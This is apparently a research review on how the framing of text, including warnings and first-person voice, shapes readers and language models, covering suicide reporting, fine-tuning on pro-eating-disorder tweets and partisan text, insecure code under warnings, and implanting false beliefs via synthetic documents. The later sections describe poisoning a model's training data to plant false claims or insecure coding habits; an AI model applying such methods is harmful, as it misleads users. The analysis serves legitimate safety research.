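These are small numbers. In *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations*, Niederkrotenthaler, Sonneck and colleagues counted 185 suicides and 107 attempts between 1979 and 2009, or about nine people a year. Still, if the risk had stayed constant through 1987, the chance of 22 independent cases splitting at least as unevenly as 19 to 3 would be less than one in a thousand.

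That calculation overstates the guidelines' effect, because the association acted in response to a peak, and numbers tend to fall after a peak whatever anyone does. But the rise had lasted about three years, so the first half of 1987 was not an isolated result.

A more serious problem is that nobody followed a similar city for comparison, one where newspapers did not change their reporting, so some other change in 1987 could have caused the fall. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that the 1994 study also found no significant association between clusters of subway suicides and media reports, and concludes that the study cannot confirm causality. The review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* found no other study of reporting guidance at a single site.

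WHO adds that Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. The subway averaged six deaths a year over three decades, so most of that fall must have happened elsewhere in the city. This does not fit well with Sonneck's earlier analysis, *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, which concluded that any media influence was substantial only for particular methods. Either the new reporting had a wider effect than Sonneck thought, or something else was also lowering suicides. WHO reports that the later national fall was greatest in the regions where newspapers cooperated most, which supports the first explanation.

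The sudden, lasting drop makes some effect of the agreement plausible. But the newspapers had agreed not to report suicides, so the Vienna case is better evidence about the amount of coverage than about its wording. Other early evidence of protection has the same limitation. The four protective results in Domaradzki's review followed newspaper strikes or new guidelines. In *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, Sisask and Värnik (2012) found that only six of 56 articles examined protection.

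Canada offers a better test of wording. In 2015 suicide experts began a campaign of forums, new guidelines and informal talks with journalists, partly because the journalists' own guidelines had suggested that imitation does not happen. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 450 articles from before the campaign with 218 from after its main phase. The share that mentioned a method fell from 52.7% to 17.9%, and the share that listed community resources rose from 1.1% to 28%. But the share that gave simplistic explanations also rose, from 8.7% to 20.6%.

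Suicides in the Toronto area fell by an estimated 5.4 a month, but the change was not statistically significant. The estimate is compatible with anything from about 12 fewer deaths a month to one more. The later period also included more than a year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Sinyor and colleagues think the stories had changed too little. In 2020 and 2021, 55% of articles were still mainly about a death or an attempt, and fewer than 4% were about survival. That could explain the lack of a clear drop, but the results would look much the same if wording had little effect on deaths.

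### Stories of people who came through

In Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, Papageno believes he has lost the woman he loves and is about to kill himself when three boys remind him of other things he could do. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues named the possible benefit of such stories the Papageno effect.

The evidence came from 26 of the 497 Austrian articles, which described people who had thought about suicide without attempting it. In one, the singer Tom Jones recalled considering suicide before his first hit. After adjusting for other features, the newspaper and the month, the team found that these articles were associated with a change in the weekly suicide rate that was 0.15 deaths per 100,000 people lower (interval 0.03 to 0.27).

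The team also used a statistical method to sort articles with similar features into four groups, which they labelled suicide cases, mastery of crisis, epidemiological facts and expert opinion. Suicides fell on average only after articles in the mastery group, which made up about 9% of the total. These articles also had the fewest harmful features, so what they left out may have contributed to the fall, as well as their hopeful outlook.

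Experiments can deal with part of this problem by randomly assigning people to different stories. WHO counts eight later randomised trials that found benefits from material about coping and prevention. It also cites a meta-analysis of individual participant data by Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), which found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. This is the best evidence that a hopeful account can help, though it concerns suicidal thoughts rather than deaths.

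Researchers still depend on before-and-after comparisons to study effects on deaths. WHO describes one about a song by the American rapper Logic that had a suicide prevention line's phone number as its title. Over the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the line received about 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%).

In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) examined whole stories instead of separate features, using 6,367 articles from publications widely read in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. They classed articles as harmful if they reported a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide and the method (2,882 articles). They classed articles as protective if they contained at least one helpful element, such as a message of hope, and no suicidal act (355 articles). Suicides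 in the city rose over the four weeks after harmful articles, fell after protective ones and barely changed after the rest.

Because the team had to rebuild the categories from an earlier checklist, an article that only explained how to approach a suicidal person could count as a protective narrative without telling a story. The two groups also differ in content, since every harmful article contains a death and no protective article does. The comparison therefore can't show whether a more hopeful account of the same death would do less harm. The timing is also puzzling, because the apparent harm was strongest in the fourth week, while WHO reports that such effects usually peak within three days. Hawley and colleagues accept that chance may explain this, and they make no causal claim.

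### A warning beside unchanged material

Adding a warning or a helpline number to a story is easier than rewriting it. WHO recommends including information about help in every story about suicide, preferably at the beginning. But the Austrian results give little reason to think that this makes the rest of the article safe. Deaths rose more after articles with contact details for a support service than after articles without them, and the same was true of articles that quoted experts. After adjustment, the link with experts disappeared and the link with contact details fell just short of statistical significance.

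The contact details themselves are unlikely to have done harm. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues suggest that newspapers used experts to make sensational articles seem serious. Editors may also have added contact details to stories that already worried them. In both cases the details would be a sign of a risky article, and we can't tell from the data what would have happened without them.

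WHO reports that people who read "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths, and it recommends leaving the myths out. In Austria, the 33 articles that debunked a myth had no detectable link with a rise or fall in suicides.

A warning before a story can also work by persuading some people not to continue. It helps those who do continue only if it changes how they take the story in. Suicides among young people rose after *13 Reasons Why* despite its warnings, but there was no version without warnings to compare it with. Hawley and colleagues couldn't settle the question either, because they had too few articles that combined harmful and helpful elements. They therefore counted an article as harmful if it reported a celebrity death, or any other death and its method, whatever else it contained.

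For readers, the evidence for changing the story itself is stronger than the evidence for adding something alongside it, such as a warning. The same may not hold for a language model in training, which processes the whole text regardless of a warning at the top and can use that warning to predict the rest.

### Applying the rules to machine-written text

Checking articles by hand is slow. The Austrian coders needed about 40 hours of training before they agreed well enough to begin. To find out whether software could do the job, Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues had two human reviewers and large language models rate 40 articles against the WHO rules, then compared the ratings (*Applying language models for suicide prevention*). The comparison tests whether a model can recognise a breach. A model that recognises a sensational headline might still write one when a user asks for a news story,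 so its own writing needs a separate test.

AI developers have written their own rules. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, summarised what six companies had published by February 2026. Meta offered developers a filter for responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. This wording covers both content and attitude, because enabling depends mainly on what a response contains and endorsing on the attitude it expresses. xAI prohibited promoting or facilitating harm to human life, including the user's own. Google's policy was to direct users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI's was to acknowledge the user's feelings and point to professional care. Anthropic tested its models for agreement with a user's hopeless thoughts. DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention the subject.

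WHO and most of these companies both say to tell people where to find help, but their other rules address different situations. Journalists can't hear their readers, so WHO has no rule about agreeing with a reader who feels hopeless, although such agreement is a central danger in a conversation. The company policies, as Saltz and Leibowicz summarise them, don't cover myths about suicide, single-cause explanations or phrases such as "successful suicide". A chatbot that writes a news report for a user who is not in distress could therefore break several WHO rules without breaking its developer's.

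Saltz and Leibowicz also argue that a chatbot that displays a crisis number and ends the conversation may not give adequate support by clinical standards. The chatbot would still pass a test that only checked for the number.

WHO advises writing "increasing suicide rates" instead of "suicide epidemic". Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues turned this advice into a measure by scoring an article 1 if it referred to a suicide epidemic and 0 if it did not. A researcher could have a model write a hundred short news items from the same official figures and score them the same way, but would first have to decide whether to count the phrase when an item only reports someone else's use of it.

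| Invented output | Contains the phrase | Model uses it as its own description |
|---|---|---|
| "Suicide rates rose for the third year in a row." | 0 | 0 |
| "The region faces a suicide epidemic." | 1 | 1 |
| "The minister spoke of a 'suicide epidemic'." | 1 | 0 |
| "Editors should avoid the phrase 'suicide epidemic'." | 1 | 0 |

The first score suits a study of readers, because they see the phrase regardless of who used it. The second is more useful for studying the assistant's attitude. Suppose the second score was 1 for 4 outputs in 100 before the model trained on a set of news stories, and for 15 in 100 afterwards. That would be evidence that the model's wording had changed, but not evidence of endorsement, since a writer can call suicide an epidemic and deplore it.

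Approval is harder to score. The Canadian checklist included an item for statements that approve of suicide, but Sinyor and colleagues dropped it because their coders no longer agreed on it reliably. Fewer than 1% of the articles glorified or romanticised suicide, so the coders may have had few clear examples. Researchers who measure endorsement in a model's answers could have the same problem, and would need to report how often independent raters agreed.

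## Models trained on posts from eating-disorder communities

Some online communities treat an eating disorder as a way of life, while others spend much of their time criticising those communities. A research group at the University of Southern California trained a separate language model on posts from each side, then gave both models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. This seems to be the closest published test of whether a model adopts the attitude of the accounts it learns from.

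In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) wanted to estimate the risk of eating disorders in a whole community without questioning its members. They were not building a chatbot, and they expected their models to reproduce harmful views.

### From tweets to six models

The team collected 2.6 million tweets that 557,000 users posted between October 2022 and March 2023. They searched for terms common in eating-disorder communities and terms about dieting, weight-loss drugs and body positivity. They then linked users who had retweeted each other and used an algorithm to find groups with many such links. GPT-4 summarised 200 posts from each of the 20 largest groups. The team discarded three groups as irrelevant and merged the rest into six communities: pro-disorder, anti-disorder, keto and diet, weight-loss drugs, body image, and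 healthy lifestyle.

Sorting users by retweets was a good choice because pro- and anti-disorder users rarely retweet each other. A keyword search would have mixed them together, since they use the same nickname for eating-disorder Twitter.

The pro-disorder posts are not all harmful. *Radicalized by Thinness* (Lerman, Karnati and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of these communities, found that many conversations promoted or justified disordered eating, but that members also gave each other emotional support. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) reports that Twitter moderated pro-disorder content loosely, while Reddit has banned pro-anorexia forums since 2018. The tweets therefore probably express approval of disordered eating more openly than Reddit posts from the same period would.

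Chu and colleagues kept only original tweets, removed links and hashtags, and selected up to 10,000 from each community, preferring those that another language model could predict best. The pro-disorder community supplied the full 10,000, but the anti-disorder community had only 2,900.

The team used each tweet, word for word, as the answer to one of 20 prompts, such as "What would you tweet?" None of the prompts named the community. The team mixed these pairs with 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers so that the model could still do other tasks. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3, an open model from Meta, on each of the six mixtures. Tweets made up about 16% of the examples for the pro-disorder model and 5% for the anti-disorder model.

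### How well the models imitated their communities

To test the imitation, the team had each model write tweets on 27 topics related to eating disorders, and discarded any that closely resembled a training tweet. For comparison, they put 250 of the community's tweets in the prompt of a model without this fine-tuning.

An expert on eating disorders in social media compared 300 pairs of tweets, with one tweet in each pair from each kind of model, and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248. If the two models had been equally good, the expert would have chosen the fine-tuned model's tweet about 150 times. But this was one person's judgement, based on in-group language, typical themes, capitalisation and coherence. A tweet could meet most of these criteria without expressing the community's view of eating disorders.

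Automatic measures mostly agreed with the expert. A classifier trained on real tweets was used to identify which of six communities a model was imitating. It scored 0.53 for the fine-tuned models and 0.40 for the prompted model, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. Chu and colleagues also measured how far the generated tweets were from real ones in meaning. Fine-tuning reduced this distance from 1.16 to 0.82 for the pro-disorder community and from 0.84 to 0.42 for the anti-disorder one, but increased it from 0.90 to 1.99 for the weight-loss drug community. That community had supplied the full 10,000 tweets, so a large sample didn't guarantee a good imitation.

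Harm was harder to measure. Two raters with expertise in eating disorders judged whether each of 360 real and generated tweets promoted or glorified unhealthy dieting or treated bodies as objects. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.453, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed on a category of harm for only 41 tweets. Divided among six communities and three sources of tweets, those 41 average about two per group, too few to show whether fine-tuning reproduced each community's level of harm.

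A toxicity score would have been a poor substitute, since the anti-disorder community posted the most toxic tweets, apparently out of anger. A developer who filtered toxic posts out of the training data could remove more of the criticism than of the posts being criticized.

### The screening results

The questionnaire was the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener. Five of its questions make up the Weight Concerns Scale, which runs from 0 to 100. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the team kept the most common answer.

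The pro-disorder model scored highest, at 45.0, followed by the keto and diet model at 33.3. The other four scored much lower, at 16.7 for weight-loss drugs, 15.0 for body image, and 13.3 for both healthy lifestyle and anti-disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* counts a score of 47 or more as high risk in people, which is just above the pro-disorder model's score. *The weight concerns scale in Australian adolescents* notes that many studies support this cut-off.

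Both communities discuss eating disorders, so if the models had learned only the topic, both should have expressed a preoccupation with weight. Only one did, and the gap between 45.0 and 13.3 suggests that the models also learned something about framing.

### Five answers behind each score

Chu and colleagues published the most common answers, so the table can show how many points each one adds to the total score.

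| Question | Pro-disorder model | Keto and diet model | Anti-disorder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight compared with others | A little less (5.0) | About the same (10.0) | A lot less (0) |
| Fear of gaining a little weight | Moderate (10.0) | Moderate (10.0) | Moderate (10.0) |
| Most recent diet | About six months ago (6.7) | Never (0) | About a year ago (3.3) |
| Importance of weight | More than most things (13.3) | More than most things (13.3) | Not important (0) |
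| Feeling fat | Sometimes (10.0) | Never (0) | Never (0) |
| Total | 45.0 | 33.3 | 13.3 |

Some of these answers are strange. The model trained on tweets about keto and dieting answered that it had never been on a diet, and the pro-disorder model answered that it worried about its weight a little less than other people do. The pro- and anti-disorder models gave the same answer about fear of gaining weight. Nearly three quarters of the gap between them comes from two questions, one about the importance of weight and one about feeling fat.

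The order of the options could also explain part of the gap, because language models often favour a particular letter. The models had to reply with a letter, and on these questions later letters mean more concern. The pro-disorder model chose "c" four times out of five. A model that always chose "c" would score 50, and one that always chose "a" would score 0. Chu and colleagues do not report a run with the options reversed.

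Taking the most common answer also hides how consistently the model gave it. An answer the model gave 26 times out of 50 counts the same as one it gave every time. The team trained one model per community and reported no margin of error, so we don't know how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

The three yes-or-no criteria for risk are less reliable than the scores. A model meets one criterion if it answers that it is at least moderately afraid of gaining weight. The anti-disorder model gave that answer, but the results list it as not meeting the criterion. Another criterion depends on questions about harmful ways of controlling weight. The keto and body-image models gave identical answers to these questions, but only the keto model is listed as meeting the criterion.

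### What the gap says about framing

The most important missing comparison is with Llama-3 before it was trained on any of the tweets. The healthy-lifestyle model scored 13.3, the same as the anti-disorder model, and two others were close. Llama-3 may score about 13 to 17 whenever nothing in its training pushes it towards concern about weight. If so, the pro-disorder tweets raised the score and the anti-disorder tweets did not change it. That would still be evidence that framing matters, but not that the two models learned opposite attitudes. The anti-disorder model's score also had less chance to change, because that model was trained on fewer than a third as many tweets.

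The two sets of tweets differ in content too. Pro-disorder users often write about their own bodies and what they want to change, while anti-disorder users write mostly about other people, whom they call toxic and want to avoid. The questionnaire asks about the respondent's own weight and eating, which the pro-disorder tweets discuss far more directly. A model could therefore get a high score by learning what members report about themselves.

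An earlier method from the same group, *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024), would have come closer to holding the topic fixed. A stronger model reads posts from several communities on one topic and writes a question that the communities would answer differently. Each community's model then trains on that community's answer. Chu and colleagues instead used the tweets themselves, which was cheaper and kept the original wording.

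Even a reliable score would not measure endorsement. The statement "My weight is more important to me than most things" describes the speaker without recommending anything to others. Chu and colleagues trained the models to speak as members of a community, so an admiring tweet about thinness would be a successful imitation. The 52,000 ordinary examples taught the models to follow instructions, but the team did not add the training that commercial chatbots usually receive on how to respond to a user with an eating disorder.

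The result is more relevant to assistants because the questionnaire didn't ask for a tweet or tell the model to answer as a member. All six models had also trained on the same 52,000 ordinary answers, so they could have used the community's voice only for tweets and a neutral one for everything else. If the scores are real, the pro-disorder model used the community's voice in its questionnaire answers too.

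### Models trained on partisan text

Political text allows a better comparison, because opposing sides write about the same people and policies. Chu and colleagues built on *CommunityLM* (2022), in which Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They had each model complete sentences about 30 public figures and groups, then scored the completions as positive or negative. In 97% of cases, comparing the two models' scores correctly predicted which party's voters liked the person or group more.

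This is less impressive than it looks. Democrats were the more favourable side for 70% of the items, so always answering "Democrats" would be right 70% of the time. Searching the original tweets for a surname and averaging the sentiment of the matches was right 93% of the time, with no training. The models clearly reproduced partisan opinions, but mostly by repeating training tweets. About two thirds of the generated tweets that Jiang and colleagues checked were copies.

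In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) more closely reproduced how models are exposed to opinions in pretraining. They continued pretraining two small models on left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist text from news sites and Reddit, then measured the models' agreement with 62 political statements. The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. In the largest change, left-leaning Reddit posts moved one model from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most changes were small, though, and more data or longer training did not push the models to the extremes.

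The training text also affected how the models classified other people's writing. When Feng and colleagues then trained them to detect hate speech, the models trained on left-leaning text were generally better at recognising attacks on minorities, and those trained on right-leaning text were generally better at recognising attacks on men and white people. This is harder to explain as copying, because the models had to label unfamiliar posts.

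Unlike both of those teams, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used a finished assistant in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions and gave each one a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. Because the three sets used the same questions, this design isolates the effect of framing much better than the eating-disorder experiment does.

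Training on right-leaning or left-leaning answers moved most of the model's views in the same direction on topics that the training never mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment. Opinions on neutral subjects such as jigsaw puzzles hardly changed. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-4.1 also shifted its answers in the direction of the examples, but by less.

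The balanced answers also moved the model slightly to the right of where it started, so text that seems neutral to its writers can still shift a model.

Graham and colleagues also rewrote the answers in a chatbot's usual tone without changing the content, which weakened the shift. A plausible explanation is that academic prose signals a particular kind of author, while the chatbot's own tone makes the model less likely to adopt a new character. If so, raw forum posts might affect a model more than the same opinions rewritten as polite answers.

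Their tests for extreme views gave a less clear result. On questions meant to elicit hard-left statements, the original model scored 0.11 out of 1, the left-trained model 0.37 and the right-trained model 0.31. Fine-tuning on either side therefore made extreme left-wing statements more likely. Part of what looks like a learned attitude may be a general weakening of the assistant's caution.

Training models on opposite preferences can shift their views in similar ways. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political beliefs moved well away from the original model's, but usually in a similar way. A researcher who had trained only the Southern model might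 have attributed the change to its preference for Southern teams.

### Training on depressed and self-critical text

*Eeyore* is a model that plays a depressed client so that trainee counsellors can practise. Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trained it on 3,042 real conversations between people, including threads from Reddit's depression forums and transcripts of counselling sessions. Each example began with a profile of the client, such as age, symptoms and habits of thought, and the model learned to write that client's lines. The team then refined it using the preferences of mental health experts. They tested how realistic the model was, so the results don't show how it would answer a user without a profile. Testing this would be an easy way to find out whether clearly labelling a depressed role keeps the model from sounding depressed outside that role.

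Other researchers have used machine-written text, which is easier to control. In *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models* (2024), Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues trained small models on 200 depressive sentences and found that their scores rose on adapted depression and anxiety scales. Training on 280 sentences that presented life as understandable, manageable and meaningful lowered the scores. This looks a little like the Papageno effect, but these models only fill in missing words and judge whether one sentence follows from another, so they have no assistant voice.

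In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) fine-tuned two finished assistants. Each training example described an everyday situation and four possible reactions, and the model had to output the number of an unhealthy one. On a depression questionnaire, a model trained on depressive choices gave severe answers a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.13 after training on healthy choices. But a control model, trained to pick reactions that were merely negative, reached 0.82, so most of the effect could come from general negativity. The depressive training also had a more specific effect, as the model trained on depressive choices scored only 0.26 on paranoia, compared with 0.66 for the control model.

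A similar control would have helped in interpreting the pro-disorder model's score. Training another model on unhappy tweets about work or loneliness, for example, would have shown how much of the score came from low mood and how much from views about weight.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment of this kind. The team had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being worthless or capable. They trained ten assistants on a few hundred reactions for each belief. They then used a questionnaire by clinicians that described new situations and offered six replies, one for each belief, and recorded which reply each model gave the highest probability. On kinds of question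 that the training had not covered, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this pattern.

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in different ways, which tests directly whether a model learns less from a thought when the text attributes it to somebody else. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

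| How the training text presented the sentences | Shift towards the trained belief |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| Thoughts of another person, called Sam | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own therapy diary | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

Attributing the words to Sam removed only a quarter of the effect, and the worksheet format removed half. The formats ranked in the same order in two other models. They differ in more than the speaker, and the diary had less effect than Sam's thoughts even though it was in the first person. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model produces the words as its own reply. In the eating-disorder experiment, every tweet was the model's own reply, so the tweets probably had a stronger effect than they would have had as quotations.

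The beliefs also carried over to the assistant role. During training, the instructions said that the model was an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues removed these instructions or replaced them with the instruction to be a helpful assistant, the shift was still 44% to 88% as large. On factual questions that both could answer, models trained to sound incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to sound capable.

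But the models still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests. A model can apparently take on a bleak view of itself without becoming more likely to help with harm. The experiment doesn't show whether such a model would also endorse harm, because none of the six beliefs expresses approval of anything dangerous.

Published experiments that train an assistant on real self-harm or recovery posts are hard to find. Chu and colleagues included a term for eating-disorder recovery in their search, but none of their six communities was a recovery community. Recovery posts would make a better contrast with pro-disorder posts than the anti-disorder tweets did, because people who write them often describe the same behaviour in the first person and regret it.

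## Harmful code and false documents with warnings attached

When a harmful text lacks the regret of a recovery post, a developer could put a warning above it without changing the wording. This takes little work, but the warning may not limit what the model learns. Researchers have tested whether it does, using insecure code and documents full of false claims. These are not accounts of harm, but they let an experimenter change the label on a text while keeping the text much the same.

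### Insecure code under a warning

Code suits this kind of test because a reviewer can check each output for known flaws. In one common flaw, a program pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, which lets the visitor run their own commands.

Enkhbayar (2025, *Learning from Negative Examples*) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on five sets of texts. The sets contained insecure code presented as correct, insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE", prose about the flaws with no code, stories and news articles that mentioned the flaws indirectly, or only secure code. Enkhbayar mixed clean code into every set, as a developer might in practice. He then had each model write ordinary programs, such as a database query or a login, where it would be easy to introduce a flaw.

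| Training text | Outputs with insecure code | Count, if out of 30 | 95% interval | Outputs repeating the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 5 | 7% to 34% | 0% |
| Insecure code, shown plainly | 83.3% | 25 | 66% to 93% | 0% |
| Insecure code under warnings | 76.7% | 23 | 59% to 88% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws | 33.3% | 10 | 19% to 51% | 12% |
| Indirect mentions | 23.3% | 7 | 12% to 41% | 0% |
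| Secure code only | 10.0% | 3 | 3% to 26% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings give essentially no protection, and advises developers to treat everything in the training data as an example the model may follow. The counts and intervals in the table are not Enkhbayar's and depend on an assumed number of outputs. Enkhbayar's conclusion looks weaker once that number is taken into account.

### What thirty outputs can establish

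Enkhbayar does not state how many outputs each model produced. But all six rates of insecure code are multiples of one thirtieth, and 30 is the smallest number of outputs that could give all of them. If each model had produced 60 outputs, all six counts of insecure code would have to be even, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. No whole number of outputs out of 30 comes to the 12% in the last column, so that figure may be based on a different number of outputs.

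If there were 30 outputs, the gap between plain and warned training is 25 against 23, or two outputs. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.067 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.833 \times 0.167}{30} + \frac{0.767 \times 0.233}{30}} = 0.067 \pm 0.202$$

The data are therefore compatible with warnings lowering the rate of insecure code by about 27 percentage points or raising it by about 14.

Enkhbayar reports that the difference is not statistically significant. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, but the true rates may still differ. With so few outputs, Fisher's exact test would miss quite large effects. The plain model wrote insecure code 25 times, so the difference would have been significant only if the warned model had written it 17 times or fewer.

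The model trained on prose wrote insecure code twice as often as the original model (10 outputs against 5). Enkhbayar treats this as a real increase, but the difference is not significant either (p is about 0.23). If a non-significant difference showed that a model learns as much from warned code as from plain code, it would also show that a model learns nothing from prose.

To show that two rates are nearly equal, a researcher should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Wu and colleagues used a margin of five points in their study of first-person reactions. Just narrowing Enkhbayar's interval to five points either way would take nearly 500 outputs from each model. The comparison would also need several training runs, since two models trained on the same texts can turn out differently, and Enkhbayar reports only one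 rate for each set.

The results still support part of the conclusion. The warned model wrote insecure code 60 points more often than the original model, with an interval of roughly 40 to 80 points, so the warnings clearly didn't stop it from learning to produce the code. They may have reduced the effect by an amount the experiment was too small to detect.

### The warning came back with the code

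All 30 outputs from the warning-trained model repeated the warning, but only 23 contained insecure code, so about seven must have attached the warning to code that lacked the flaws Enkhbayar was looking for. The model seems to have learned to treat the warning as a standard part of an answer, whether or not the code was insecure.

The two models produced insecure code at a similar rate, but the warning-trained model also reproduced the warnings. The plain model offered insecure code without a warning in 25 outputs, and the warning-trained model did so in none.

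An assistant that gives a user a flawed login program labelled "DO NOT USE" has provided harmful content but has not endorsed it. The label may be of little use, since the user can delete it and a coding agent might run the program anyway. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in models' reasoning, has a category called "performative safety" for superficial warnings that accompany harmful information without preventing it. A model that constantly produced harmful content with such warnings could still have an endorsement rate of zero.

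The repetition also leaves a gap in the experiment. If $W$ stands for an answer that contains the warning, the rate of insecure code is

$$P(\text{insecure}) = P(W)\,P(\text{insecure} \mid W) + P(\text{no } W)\,P(\text{insecure} \mid \text{no } W)$$

For the warning-trained model, $P(W)$ was 1, so the whole 76.7% comes from answers with a warning, and we don't know what the model would write without one. It might still write insecure code. Or it might have learned that insecure code follows a warning, and would return to the original 16.7% without the warning. In that case the model would be using the context properly, and the problem would be that it had also learned to write the warning itself.

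These possibilities are easy to separate. An experimenter could begin each answer with a line of ordinary code and let the model continue, or keep the warnings in the training text but exclude them from the loss, so that the model reads them without learning to write them. Enkhbayar reports neither test, and the claim that models learn "what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there" depends on their results. A model that wrote insecure code only after a warning would still have learned what tends to follow a context, but for a user it would be very different from a model that wrote insecure code without one.

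### Shared features in a second model

Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder to look for an explanation inside Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature based on the kinds of text that activate it.

One feature, with a label about running code, had an activation of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on insecure code without warnings. When tested on insecure code with warnings, the probe flagged it with complete confidence. Enkhbayar infers that the model has failed to separate "describing X" from "performing X".

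The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The model was writing out insecure code in both conditions, so a feature that tracks insecure code should be active in both. A fairer test would compare the code with a prose description of the same flaw. Another feature might also distinguish the two contexts even though they share this one. A person who reads a forged banknote's serial number aloud, once as a cashier and once as an expert witness, uses much the same parts of the brain both times but still knows which job they are doing.

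Changing the features gave mixed results. Suppressing or amplifying the shared feature while the model was writing made no significant difference, so the feature may accompany insecure code without being needed to produce it. Setting four other features to zero during writing left the rate at 88%, but holding features at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of general coding ability. This suggests that the features matter for learning insecure code, but it provides little evidence about warnings, because Enkhbayar doesn't compare the effect on warned and plain code.

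Enkhbayar also tried 15 system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) and concludes that prompting does not solve the problem. Telling the model to write secure code had no effect, while telling it that security didn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7% to 20%. But 7% is far below the 76.7% for the warning-trained model, and Enkhbayar doesn't explain the difference. If only two outputs out of 30 are insecure, a safety instruction can't lower the rate by much. One prompt, which told the model that its training might be compromised, did reduce the rate to zero, but Enkhbayar considers it impractical because a developer would already need to know about the problem.

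These results all concern code and come from models with at most three billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The experiments on false documents used a much larger model.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *Believe It or Not* how deeply a model believes a false claim after training on documents that assert it. The documents were synthetic, meaning that a machine wrote them to look like ordinary web pages or stories.

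The team chose 24 false claims and, for each one, wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then used a language model to turn each description into 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents, averaging about 500 tokens. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and used the result to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant. In most experiments they implanted one claim at a time.

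Some of the claims were easy to believe, such as an invented news event or the idea that children dream in black and white. The team called others egregious, such as a different law of gravity. To measure belief, they asked the model open questions and had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. They also used indirect tests. For example, a model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F had to write software for a smart oven.

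Training on the documents worked well for the plausible claims, usually after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The models applied these claims in related tasks and defended them over four rounds of debate with another model. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered its belief only slightly, though belief in the egregious claims was easier to weaken.

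Slocum and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect by labelling the documents. In one version, every document opened with a sentence saying that somebody had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Another labelled each document as a fake from a country called "Makebelievistan".

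| What the training text included | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short statement that the document is false | Documents | Weaker belief in egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| The same, plus a list of the false parts | Documents | Weaker belief in egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
| Statement that the content is false | Chats | Weaker belief in egregious claims, no change for the rest |
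| The false story and an instruction to pretend it is true | Documents | No belief in egregious claims, weaker belief in others on one hard test |
| The false story and an instruction to pretend it is true | Chats | No belief in any type of claim |

Labels therefore weakened belief only in claims the model already had strong reasons to doubt. Models came to believe the plausible claims about as much when the training documents were openly marked as false as when they were unmarked.

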